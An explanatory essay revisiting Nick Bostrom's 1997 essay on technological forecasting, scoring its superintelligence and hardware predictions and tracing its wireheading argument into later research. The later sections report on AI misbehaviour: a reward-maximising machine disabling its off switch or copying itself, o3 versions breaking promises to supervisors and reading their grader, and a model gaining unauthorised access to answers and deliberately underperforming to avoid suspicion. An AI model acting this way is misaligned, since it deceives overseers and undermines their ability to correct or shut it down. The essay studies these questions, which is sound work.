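# Nick Bostrom's 1997 essay "Predictions from Philosophy?": its forecasts, its arguments and its proposal, revisited in 2026

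## What did the 1997 essay propose and predict?

Nick Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) is an online essay on the future of technology and on who should study it. Bostrom, a Swede, was then a 24-year-old doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics and had not yet published a journal paper. He would later direct Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and write *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. In the essay, he urges other philosophers to take up technological forecasting and gives examples of what the work would be like. These include better-than-even odds of superhuman intelligence within 40 years, and short arguments about human extinction, alien life, the motives of superhuman minds and the possibility that our universe is a computer simulation.

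Bostrom dated the first version 9 April 1997 and revised it on 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998. He had already posted the passage on superhuman motives to an email list in January 1997, as *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), and asked for comments. Robin Hanson (1997), replying under the same title, suggested that a superintelligence might want its own wants to stay the same. Bostrom's post already included a rule against tampering with one's own motivation, which he calls stability in the surviving essay. By July he was referring list members to the paper, as in his message *Re: After the Singularity* (1997). The acknowledgements name 23 people, a mix of academic philosophers such as Derek Parfit and Nancy Cartwright and technologists such as Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology.

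The essay later appeared in volume 7 of the periodical *Colloquia Manilana*. Bostrom gives the year as 2000 on *Some additional old, moldy items*, the page of his website that now lists the essay, and as 1999 in his *Curriculum Vitae*. He seems to have lost interest in it early. In 2003, *Nick Bostrom's home page* listed it under "Miscellaneous & old hat" with the label "Popular", but labelled its companion paper, "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), "Academic". Almost nobody has discussed the essay in print. The closest thing to a discussion is Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom that includes his phrase "the philosophy of technological prediction" but doesn't name the essay.

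The surviving text is the 1998 revision, which contains passages written at different times. In one, Bostrom dates the first atom laser to "a month ago". In another, he describes a demonstration at a summer 1997 conference, held after he had finished the first version. That description is in the section on transhumanism, which also contains his 70-year forecast, so the forecast may be later than April 1997. The text doesn't make clear which year he was counting from, so his deadlines are best given as ranges: 2037–38 for the 40-year forecast and 2067–68 for the 70-year one.

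### Why philosophers?

Bostrom begins with a gap in the division of labour. Scientists consider some problems too hard because they draw on so many sciences, so these problems are left to politicians and the popular press, or to nobody. A few of them concern the survival of intelligent life. Consulting specialists one at a time does not fill the gap, because a policymaker who has heard from a physicist, a biologist and a computer scientist must still decide how each testimony bears on the question. Bostrom argues that this requires knowing at least the basic principles of every field involved. Somebody therefore needs an overview of all the fields, and he calls this person the polymath, or generalised scientist.

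Bostrom's first reason for recruiting the polymath from philosophy is historical. Philosophers have been free to pursue whatever inquiry interested them, and on a view he describes as popular "among philosophers", the separate sciences developed under that freedom. A science of technological prediction could develop there too. To anyone who finds the subject too subjective for a university, he replies that universities already house the philosophy of religion and of art. These arguments give philosophy departments a reason to house the new field, but they don't show that philosophers would be good at it.

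Bostrom thinks philosophers' analytic skill and practice in clarifying concepts are the right foundation for the scientific knowledge that the job requires. A philosopher who lacks a feel for how science works in practice must acquire it, and will then be "ideally suited to the task". The argument depends mostly on this condition. A physicist who learned conceptual analysis would be equally well suited, and Bostrom offers no evidence on which route is shorter.

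His remaining reason, the only one specific to philosophers, is that some classical philosophical problems have consequences for what will happen. One example is personal identity. Suppose a machine scans your brain, destroying it in the process, and runs a simulation of it on a computer. Bostrom reasons that if there is a correct answer to whether you survived, and people can reach it by thinking hard enough, informed opinion will tend to settle on it. What people believe about survival will affect whether they agree to the procedure, and their choices will shape the future. A philosopher who had worked out the answer today would therefore know something about the coming century.

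The doubtful step is the one about opinion settling. Philosophers may never agree, and the public may follow convenience or fashion whatever the philosophers conclude. Still, a forecast about the spread of such a procedure needs some assumption about what people will believe about it. Bostrom's other leading examples are the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in the order of human births that extinction is more likely to come soon than we thought, and the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever stops almost all planets from producing life that spreads through space.

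Bostrom anticipates the objection that nobody can master every science any more. He agrees that only people who have devoted their lives to theoretical physics can now advance it. He wants a few first-class minds to work full-time instead on what the results of the various sciences mean for the goals of a society or a species. Such polymaths can also specialise, by problem rather than by discipline.

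Bostrom's pages on alien life show how much knowledge even one problem can require. If an evolutionary step took a very long time, it may have been improbable, or it may have been delayed by outside conditions. Complex animals, for example, perhaps needed more oxygen than the oceans could hold until iron, microbes and volcanic gases stopped consuming it. A philosopher who does not know the geochemistry will mistake such a delay for evidence that the step was improbable, and Bostrom warns that anyone writing on the subject would have to learn a great deal first. The reply to the critic therefore reduces the expertise required by less than it seems to. Whether one person can learn enough of five or six fields to weigh the specialists' evidence is an empirical question, and in 1997 he had no track record to point to.

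Bostrom gives two answers to those who would leave the whole subject to science-fiction writers. He argues that "we can't know anything at all" about superhuman minds is itself a philosophical thesis that needs an argument, and that people will base very large decisions on guesses about the future anyway. The second answer is better because it holds even if the guesses remain poor. To address the worry that the forecaster's own values would covertly shape such work, he proposes stating results conditionally: if you want A, the most efficient action is X. He suspects that much of the knowledge we need is the same whichever goals we adopt.

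Bostrom also had a more personal motive, Khatchadourian reports. He expected superintelligent minds to make conventional philosophy obsolete, and compared the philosopher to someone digging a subway line with a shovel when a giant bulldozer is due tomorrow. He thought it would make more sense to put up a signpost so that the bulldozer starts in the right place. He also cared about the academic standing of such themes. Four days after the October revision, his message *Foundations of Transhumanism* (1997) announced a website for scholarly work on them. He feared that a master's student who chose them would struggle to convince her professors that they were more than science fiction.

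### What the terms mean

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a cognitive system that "drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way". He lists general intelligence, wisdom and scientific creativity, and presumably art, literature and social skills. A system that could outdo every living mathematician but had no social sense would not qualify. The definition does not depend on what the system is made of. Laboratory-grown brain tissue, a drug-enhanced human brain, a hybrid of brain and electronics or a large computer network would count as much as a conventional AI program. Bostrom gives the 40-year odds right beside this strict definition, but in the section on transhumanism he drops "drastically" and requires only that the system surpass the best humans in "practically every way". Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose between the two definitions, because a system could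 meet the softer one years earlier.

Uploading is the transfer of a human mind to a computer by scanning the brain's synaptic structure and simulating it. Molecular nanotechnology, or strong nanotechnology, is the design and manufacture of devices to atomic precision. The idea comes from Drexler and relies on "assemblers", molecular machines that could place atoms in almost any arrangement that physical law permits. Bostrom expects assemblers to make it possible to repair living cells, produce goods very cheaply and build computer chips far more powerful than a brain. The term is much narrower than the everyday "nanotechnology", which covers any work with very small structures, so progress in chemistry or chip-making does not by itself count as molecular nanotechnology.

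Transhumanism ties these together. Transhumanists reject the assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant, and believe that people can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, wanted the word to cover a set of questions and a scientific approach to them more than a creed. He writes that someone who favoured a century-long ban on new technology could still be a transhumanist, provided they based that view on a reasoned estimate of the consequences and not on reverence for what is natural.

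### Forecasts, arguments and a proposal

The essay contains forecasts with dates or odds, arguments, and a proposal to philosophers. Bostrom also reports many claims by other people, whose mistakes could easily be blamed on him. Hugo de Garis, who led a project in Japan, aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The builders of an American robot called Cog hoped to mimic the non-linguistic behaviour of a two-year-old within a couple of years. Bostrom mentions both projects as signs that the field was getting "really hot", but the dates are not his forecasts. He marks his own estimates with phrases such as "in my opinion".

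Bostrom presents other claims partly as other people's views and partly as his own. He describes the Technology Postulate, his 70-year forecast, as a hypothesis that transhumanists usually take for granted. He thinks there are scientific grounds for it but gives no probability. He takes the Doomsday argument from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, and the idea of a simulated universe from the roboticist Hans Moravec.

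| Kind | Claim | Bostrom's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence within 40 years (by 2037–38) | His own: "more than 50% chance" |
| Forecast | If civilization survives, several of six listed technologies feasible within 70 years (by 2067–68) | A hypothesis with grounds but no odds |
| Forecast | Extrapolations from Moore's law, the steady doubling of processor speed, very uncertain beyond 15 years | His own |
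| Argument | A mind that works for reward and can rewire itself will reward itself directly | His own, and "very preliminary" |
| Argument | Our place in the order of births makes early extinction likelier | From Carter and Leslie; once thought it flawed, now unsure |
| Argument | The absence of visible aliens tells us something about our own prospects | Builds on Hanson; reaches no firm conclusion |
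| Argument | Our universe might be a simulation | From Moravec; "very wild speculation" |
| Proposal | Philosophers should become generalists who forecast technology | His own, and the purpose of the essay |

Each kind needs its own test. The test for the proposal is whether people who took up the role discovered anything useful that specialists would have missed or reached later. Bostrom could be badly wrong about dates and right about the proposal, or the reverse.

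Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and its steps, and later events may never settle the question. If humanity lasts another million years, a defender of the Doomsday argument can reply that the conclusion was only a probability and that we happened to be born unusually early. We should judge the argument by whether later critics have found a bad step, or whether someone has repaired it and used it to support further conclusions.

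Even forecasts can be hard to check. Bostrom says one can wait and see whether the Technology Postulate is true, but he does not say how many technologies count as "several", and a technology can be feasible without anyone having built it. The forecast also applies only if civilization survives, so a collapse would leave it neither right nor wrong.

Bostrom gives incomplete odds for his 40-year forecast, and judging odds requires a scoring rule. He favours putting numbers on such questions and praises Hanson's "Idea Futures", a market for bets on disputed scientific claims that would give policymakers consensus probabilities. A common rule for scoring a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything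 scores 0.25 every time.

Suppose that "more than 50%" meant 60%. If superintelligence arrives by the deadline, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, somewhat better than the coin-tosser's 0.25. If it does not, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which is somewhat worse. An arrival by the deadline would favour the 60% forecaster over the coin-tosser by only 0.6 to 0.5, or 1.2 to 1. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would need roughly 380 independent forecasts at 60% before the expected advantage over the coin-tosser reached two standard errors.

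The figure of 60% is also a guess. At 51%, the two possible scores are about 0.24 and 0.26, so the prediction is hardly a forecast. At 90%, they are 0.01 and 0.81. Bostrom's wording fits any of these probabilities, so we will learn little about his skill as a forecaster from the outcome in 2037–38. It is more useful to check the reasons he gave for expecting superintelligence so soon, since much of the evidence on them is already available.

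## How have its technology forecasts fared so far?

Bostrom's main forecast has about eleven years left. In 1997 he gave superintelligence a better-than-even chance of arriving within 40 years, "possibly much sooner", and by December 2026 nobody had built one. His reasons are mostly in the companion paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), where he argues that computers will soon match the processing power of the human brain, that neuroscientists will learn enough about brains to supply the software, and that human-level AI will then lead quickly to superintelligence. Computers reached the power he specified within the years he gave, but the software came from a method he had largely dismissed. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence is still untested.

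### Bostrom's later dates

In the companion paper, Bostrom outlines a "case for believing" that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of this century, that is, by 2033. In a postscript added in March 2008, he said that, all things considered, he gave this less than a 50% chance. This is compatible with the essay, since someone who gives 47% by 2033 can give 53% by 2037. But if Bostrom still stood by his 1997 odds in 2008, his probability must have passed 50% in the four or five years between the two deadlines.

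Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, draws on a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), they contacted 549 people, including conference participants, Greek AI researchers and the field's most cited authors, and 170 replied. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75% chance that they would follow within 30.

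Bostrom's own view in the book is vaguer. In a passage quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he says it may be reasonable to see a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and some chance of it coming much sooner or much later. In another passage, which appears in Katja Grace's online discussion of the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), he objects that the survey medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance of still lacking human-level AI in 2075, or even 2100, seems too low to him. He gives no median of his own in either passage.

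Superintelligence would by definition be able to do what a typical human does, so anyone who accepted the survey's estimate of 50% by 2040 should have given superintelligence less than 50% by 2037–38. Bostrom thought the survey's dates were, if anything, too early. He was therefore probably less confident in 2014 than in 1997, though perhaps only slightly.

More recently he has sounded as if he expects it soon. In 2025 he told the *London Standard* that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" human-level AI and that the speed of progress impressed him, according to Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. By August 2026 Bostrom's home page opened with the remark that the birth of superintelligence was "presumably not very far off". He gave no probability in either statement. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), his working paper, is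 about when people should want superintelligence to arrive rather than when it will.

On the same home page he calls a 2003 follow-up to the companion paper "still obsolete", so he evidently thinks the original is too. The original's central calculation has held up better than that suggests.

### The hardware calculation

Bostrom estimates the brain's processing power by counting signals. He takes 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, has every synapse carry 100 signals a second, and assigns 5 bits to each signal:

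10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops

He rounds this to 10¹⁷ and treats it as close to an upper bound, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

Bostrom's lower bound comes from Moravec, who started with the retina. Engineers know how to program a computer to detect edges in an image, as the retina does, so Moravec could work out how much computing power the retina's job takes. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him 10¹⁴ ops. To get by with so little, a programmer would have to replace blocks of about 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job with less computing. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can design these replacements without first building a whole artificial brain, they will come too late to help build the first one.

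He then extrapolates from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops, and assumes that speed doubles every 12 or every 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops, about 67 times that speed, requires about 6.1 doublings, which take about six years at the faster rate and nine at the slower. We can compare his dates with the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their measured speed at solving linear equations.

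| Target (ops) | Doublings from December 1997 | Date by arithmetic (12 or 18 months) | Bostrom's dates | First TOP500 list with such a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 or 2007 | 2004–08 | June 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 or 2022 | 2015–24 | June 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 or 2024 | none given | June 2020 |

Bostrom gives 2015 and 2024 as the dates for 10¹⁷ ops, but they fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The slip doesn't change how his forecast fared, because supercomputers passed all three marks within his ranges. The TOP500 counts floating-point operations, which are not quite what Bostrom meant by ops, but the difference is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between his two bounds.

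He was also right to distrust Moore's law in the long run. He thought it had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, which meant 2012. According to the TOP500 list, the speed of the fastest machine doubled roughly every 13 months from the end of 1997 to June 2013, and then only every 21 or 22 months until June 2022. He did worse when he relied on a manufacturer's plans. In an August 2000 postscript, he expected IBM's Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005, but no machine on the list did so until 2008.

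Accurate hardware forecasts turned out to be a poor guide to when AI would arrive. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Nobody knew how to program such a machine to think. The estimate also covers only the computation needed to run a brain, and a new artificial brain would have to learn before it was useful. If it learned the way a child does, and at the same speed, it would need years of schooling. By 2022 Nvidia was selling the H100, a chip that could perform nearly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, about ten times Moravec's estimate, but even thousands of these chips together have not produced a superintelligence.

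### The predicted route

For the software, Bostrom dismissed projects such as CYC, a database that a team had been filling with facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. He favoured neural networks that learn from experience. They would need sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply, as well as a suitable initial structure and the right learning rules, for which he looked to neuroscience. In the companion paper, his "wild guess" was that it would take about 15 years, until 2012, to gain this knowledge. In the essay, he hoped for it "within the next two decades", or by 2017–18.

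Bostrom had an argument for expecting it so soon. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom reasoned that if the same tissue can learn either job, evolution cannot have specified much of the mature brain's wiring in advance. He thought two or three learning rules and a fairly uniform network might be enough, and that neuroscientists were "not very far" from knowing the rules.

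Much of this was sound. Today's leading models are general-purpose networks that start with little built-in knowledge and learn from enormous amounts of data. Bostrom was wrong about the learning rule. Engineers in 1997 already trained most networks by backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the network's error. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He also objected that it needs a correct answer to compare with every output, which the real world seldom provides. He thought that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, might scale better.

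2012, Bostrom's tentative date for neuroscience, was a landmark year for backpropagation. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used it to train a network of 650,000 neurons on two graphics chips, and they won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers still train their models with backpropagation. Language models also avoid Bostrom's second objection, because they are trained to predict the next word of a text, and the text itself contains the correct answer.

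Bostrom blamed the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s on computers with about the power of an insect's brain, and argued that past failure was therefore no evidence against future success. The same explanation largely applies to backpropagation, which needed much faster computers and much more data.

Even in 2012–13, experts did not see clearly which research approaches would lead to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which might contribute most, allowing more than one choice. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and 40% chose artificial neural networks.

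Bostrom deserves some credit for calling massively parallel computing "perhaps the most interesting approach", although he meant neural networks built directly into circuits. Today, developers mostly run neural networks as software on parallel chips descended from those made for video games.

The two projects Bostrom cited as signs of momentum fell short of their goals. MIT had stopped work on the Cog robot by 2003, before it could match a two-year-old. De Garis left his Japanese laboratory in 2000, and the CAM-Brain project never produced its planned brain of a billion artificial neurons. Bostrom was right that the field would take off, but these projects were poor evidence for it.

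### AI at the end of 2026

AI now does some things that would have counted as signs of superintelligence in 1997. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The computer-checkable version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

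Models are also working independently for longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, measures "time horizons", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 a newer METR report had led many forecasters to reconsider their dates. METR's 2025 tasks were mostly in software, so the results are mainly evidence about software work.

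Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to drastically outperform the best humans "in every way", and no model does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), argues that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Learning is a large part of general intelligence, which comes first on Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence must do better. No model yet meets even his softer wording, "practically every way".

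This unevenness comes partly from the route AI took. A machine copied from the brain's design might have had roughly human strengths and weaknesses, which would have let people tell when it reached human level and when it passed it. Today's models are far ahead of people in some subjects and behind in others, so they will meet a definition that covers every ability only when their weakest ability catches up.

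Forecasters disagree about how long that will take. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, despite the gaps he sees in current models. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he asked two researchers how likely it is that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

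The philosopher Toby Ord, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038, meaning AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. These forecasts cover slightly different things, and people who debate AI timelines in public may not be typical. Mowshowitz notes that there are also many sceptics. Still, the more cautious medians, 2038 and 2040, are close to Bostrom's deadline of 2037–38. Bostrom's odds were unusual in 1997 and now look moderate. Even in 2006, at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 people polled said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

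Bostrom's forecast depends a good deal on the last step of his argument, from human level to superintelligence. He thought this step would be short because AIs would help to build better AIs, faster chips would speed up their thinking, and one AI could copy another's skills without repeating the training. Brundage cites two doubters from the debate over the 2014 book. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single place to improve them all, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the others. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit progress in AI research, and that human intelligence might face the same limit. Hanson's objection concerns one project's lead, so superintelligence could still arrive on time if he is right. Bengio's objection matters more to the forecast, because if AI reached human level in 2035 and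 then needed 30 years to go further, Bostrom would miss his deadline by decades.

### The Technology Postulate

The 70-year forecast still has more than 40 years to run. Bostrom says that if civilization survives, several of these six things will be technologically feasible by 2067–68:

- superhuman intelligence
- constant happiness
- unlimited life span
- uploading into a virtual reality
- the start of galactic colonization
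- molecular nanotechnology.

Molecular nanotechnology has made the least progress relative to the hopes of 1997, when Bostrom thought it might arrive "within a few decades". He reported that preliminary studies had found it compatible with known physics, and he saw the main difficulty as making the first nanomachines without nanoscale tools. That is still the main difficulty, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Chemists have built machines from single molecules. One, described in Lewandowski and colleagues' *Sequence-Specific Peptide Synthesis by an Artificial Small-Molecule Machine* (2013), joins amino acids in a set order as it moves along a molecular thread, but it can make only the chain that its thread encodes.

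Uploading has advanced further, though only with small brains. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the connections among all the roughly 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues turned such a map into a simulation and used it to predict which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. Every simulated neuron has the same simple electrical behaviour, so the simulation is far from a copy of an individual fly. The human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, by Bostrom's count.

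The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends on the level of detail. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail on a machine running at 22.8 × 10¹² operations a second. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Using his own figure of 10¹¹ neurons, the result is ten times higher, about 2 × 10²⁰, or roughly 2,000 times the upper bound of 10¹⁷ in the companion paper. Blue Brain published a reconstruction of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015 and closed in 2024 without having simulated a whole human brain.

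No drug or implant produces constant happiness, although surgeons have tried electrical brain stimulation on patients with severe depression. Jeanne Calment, who died in August 1997 at 122, still has the longest documented human lifespan. Every spacecraft launched so far would need at least tens of thousands of years to travel the distance to the nearest star, and nobody has built a self-replicating probe.

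These separate records may matter less than they seem to, because the six items are not independent. Bostrom argues that superintelligence would quickly lead to molecular nanotechnology, since a superintelligence could work out how to build it, and that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superintelligence, since it would make it possible to build fast replicas of the best human brains. He also expects nanotechnology to bring uploading and self-replicating space probes. If he is right, several of the six would become feasible soon after the first of these two breakthroughs. In 1997 he thought either might come first, and AI is now well ahead.

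## Which of its arguments have survived later work?

Bostrom expected superintelligence to lead to most of the other technologies, so much would depend on what such a system tried to do. His short argument about machine motives matters more now than it did in 1997, although it relies on two assumptions that later writers have questioned. He also hoped philosophy would yield predictions about human extinction, simulated worlds and alien life. He later greatly improved the argument about simulated worlds, but the other two topics have not produced a usable forecast.

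### A machine that rewards itself

Bostrom calls a system "autopotent" if it has complete power over itself and complete knowledge of itself. It could rewrite its own program, say, or rewire itself with a robot arm, and it would understand its own design as well as a superb future neuroscientist might understand a brain. He expects superintelligences to become autopotent, either because people allow it or through their own cunning. He then argues as follows:

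1. People give the system a task, such as a hard physics problem, and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds.
2. If pleasure is the system's ultimate goal, solving the problem is only a means.
3. The system can switch on the pleasure directly, make it as intense as possible and keep it on indefinitely.
4. This is a far more efficient way to get pleasure, so the system drops the physics problem and has no interest in any other task.

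Researchers now call this wireheading. Bostrom's remedy is to give the system an external goal. If its ultimate goal is for the physics problem to be solved, it has no reason to give itself pleasure or a false belief that it has succeeded, because it knows that neither would solve the problem. He thinks pleasure could still play some part if the system also had a rule against rewiring its own motives.

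The remedy is hard to apply. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed idealised agents that could use a "delusion box" to choose their own sensory inputs. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to feed itself the maximum. An agent with a goal also uses the box if it judges success by its inputs. A goal is external in Bostrom's sense only if it concerns the world itself rather than the agent's evidence about it, but designers can usually reward a machine only on the basis of evidence.

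In step 4, Bostrom also assumes, in brackets, that the system is sure its human supervisors won't interfere. Real supervisors probably would, since a machine that has stopped working on physics is expensive and useless. If there is a 1% chance each year that they will switch it off, it can expect about 100 years of pleasure. Cutting that risk to 0.01% a year would raise the expected time to about 10,000 years, so the system has a strong reason to disable the off switch, copy itself or acquire defences.

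Ring and Orseau reached a similar result for a reward-maximising agent whose code the environment can alter. Under reasonable conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Bostrom corrected the argument himself in his 2014 book, where he compared a wireheading AI to an addict who works hard to secure a supply of the drug. He pointed out that feeling the reward might occupy only a small part of the machine, and the rest could acquire resources and guard against interruption. The 1997 essay presents wireheading as a malfunction that ruins a useful machine, but without the assumption about supervisors, wireheading gives the machine a motive to seize power.

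### Do trained systems want reward?

The argument applies only to a system whose ultimate goal is its reward, and training a model with rewards doesn't necessarily give it that goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alex Turner made this objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that reward shapes the system during training but the system may never adopt reward as a goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats one of Turner's examples, an AI that has learned to grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. This AI might understand that it could rewire its reward circuit and still have no inclination to do so, because the habits it learned are about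 trash.

Turner's objection leaves Bostrom's reasoning intact but makes it an empirical question whether the reasoning applies to any real system. The evidence is easy to misread, because a model can exploit its reward without thinking about it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model takes unintended actions that score highly, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. Bostrom's argument requires reward-seeking. A well-known game-playing program that made its boat spin in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers intended.

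Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

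| Version of o3 | Broke promise when taught that the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty changed much more, becoming honest.

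The same pattern appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, while its choices among the other three changed little. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. Turner argued only that reward need not become a target, so these results don't refute him, but they suggest that it can.

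It is still unclear how general the effect is. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results may be right.

These models also remain some way from Bostrom's imagined machine, because none of them is autopotent, and pleasing a grader is different from rewiring oneself. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns a system that wants reward for its own sake. Still, some of the behaviour comes close. In tests for reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of attempts. Højmark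 and colleagues also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. A system that reasons this way is taking account of its supervisors, whom Bostrom had assumed away.

*Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy mathematical model, that reward-seeking may become more likely as developers train models on a wider range of tasks. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training episodes evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced only 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced 10,000 times. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Whether real models behave this way has to be measured. Apollo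 Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments against each other.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several goals that would make a model perform well in training. It also cautions that training is far from certain to produce any of them, partly because developers have techniques that help well-intentioned models score just as highly. The premise that Bostrom took for granted in 1997 therefore seems to be true of some models to some degree, and the degree depends on how developers train them.

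### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom also warned against assuming that the laws of human psychology carry over to superintelligences. He saw no reason to think such minds would devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits, as some people expected, unless somebody built them that way. He argued that a machine that could attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to something useful, such as acquiring more computing power.

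In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom turned the warning into a claim about which minds are possible. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making paperclips and resist any attempt to change that goal, or it could want only to serve humanity and have no wish to rebel. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalised this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

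In the 2012 paper, Bostrom also argues that most final goals give an agent similar reasons to keep existing, acquire resources and leave its goals unchanged. In 1997 he had suggested adding a rule against rewiring one's own motives. By 2012 he thought that almost any goal about the future would itself give an agent a reason not to change its motives. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips would make fewer if it stopped wanting them.

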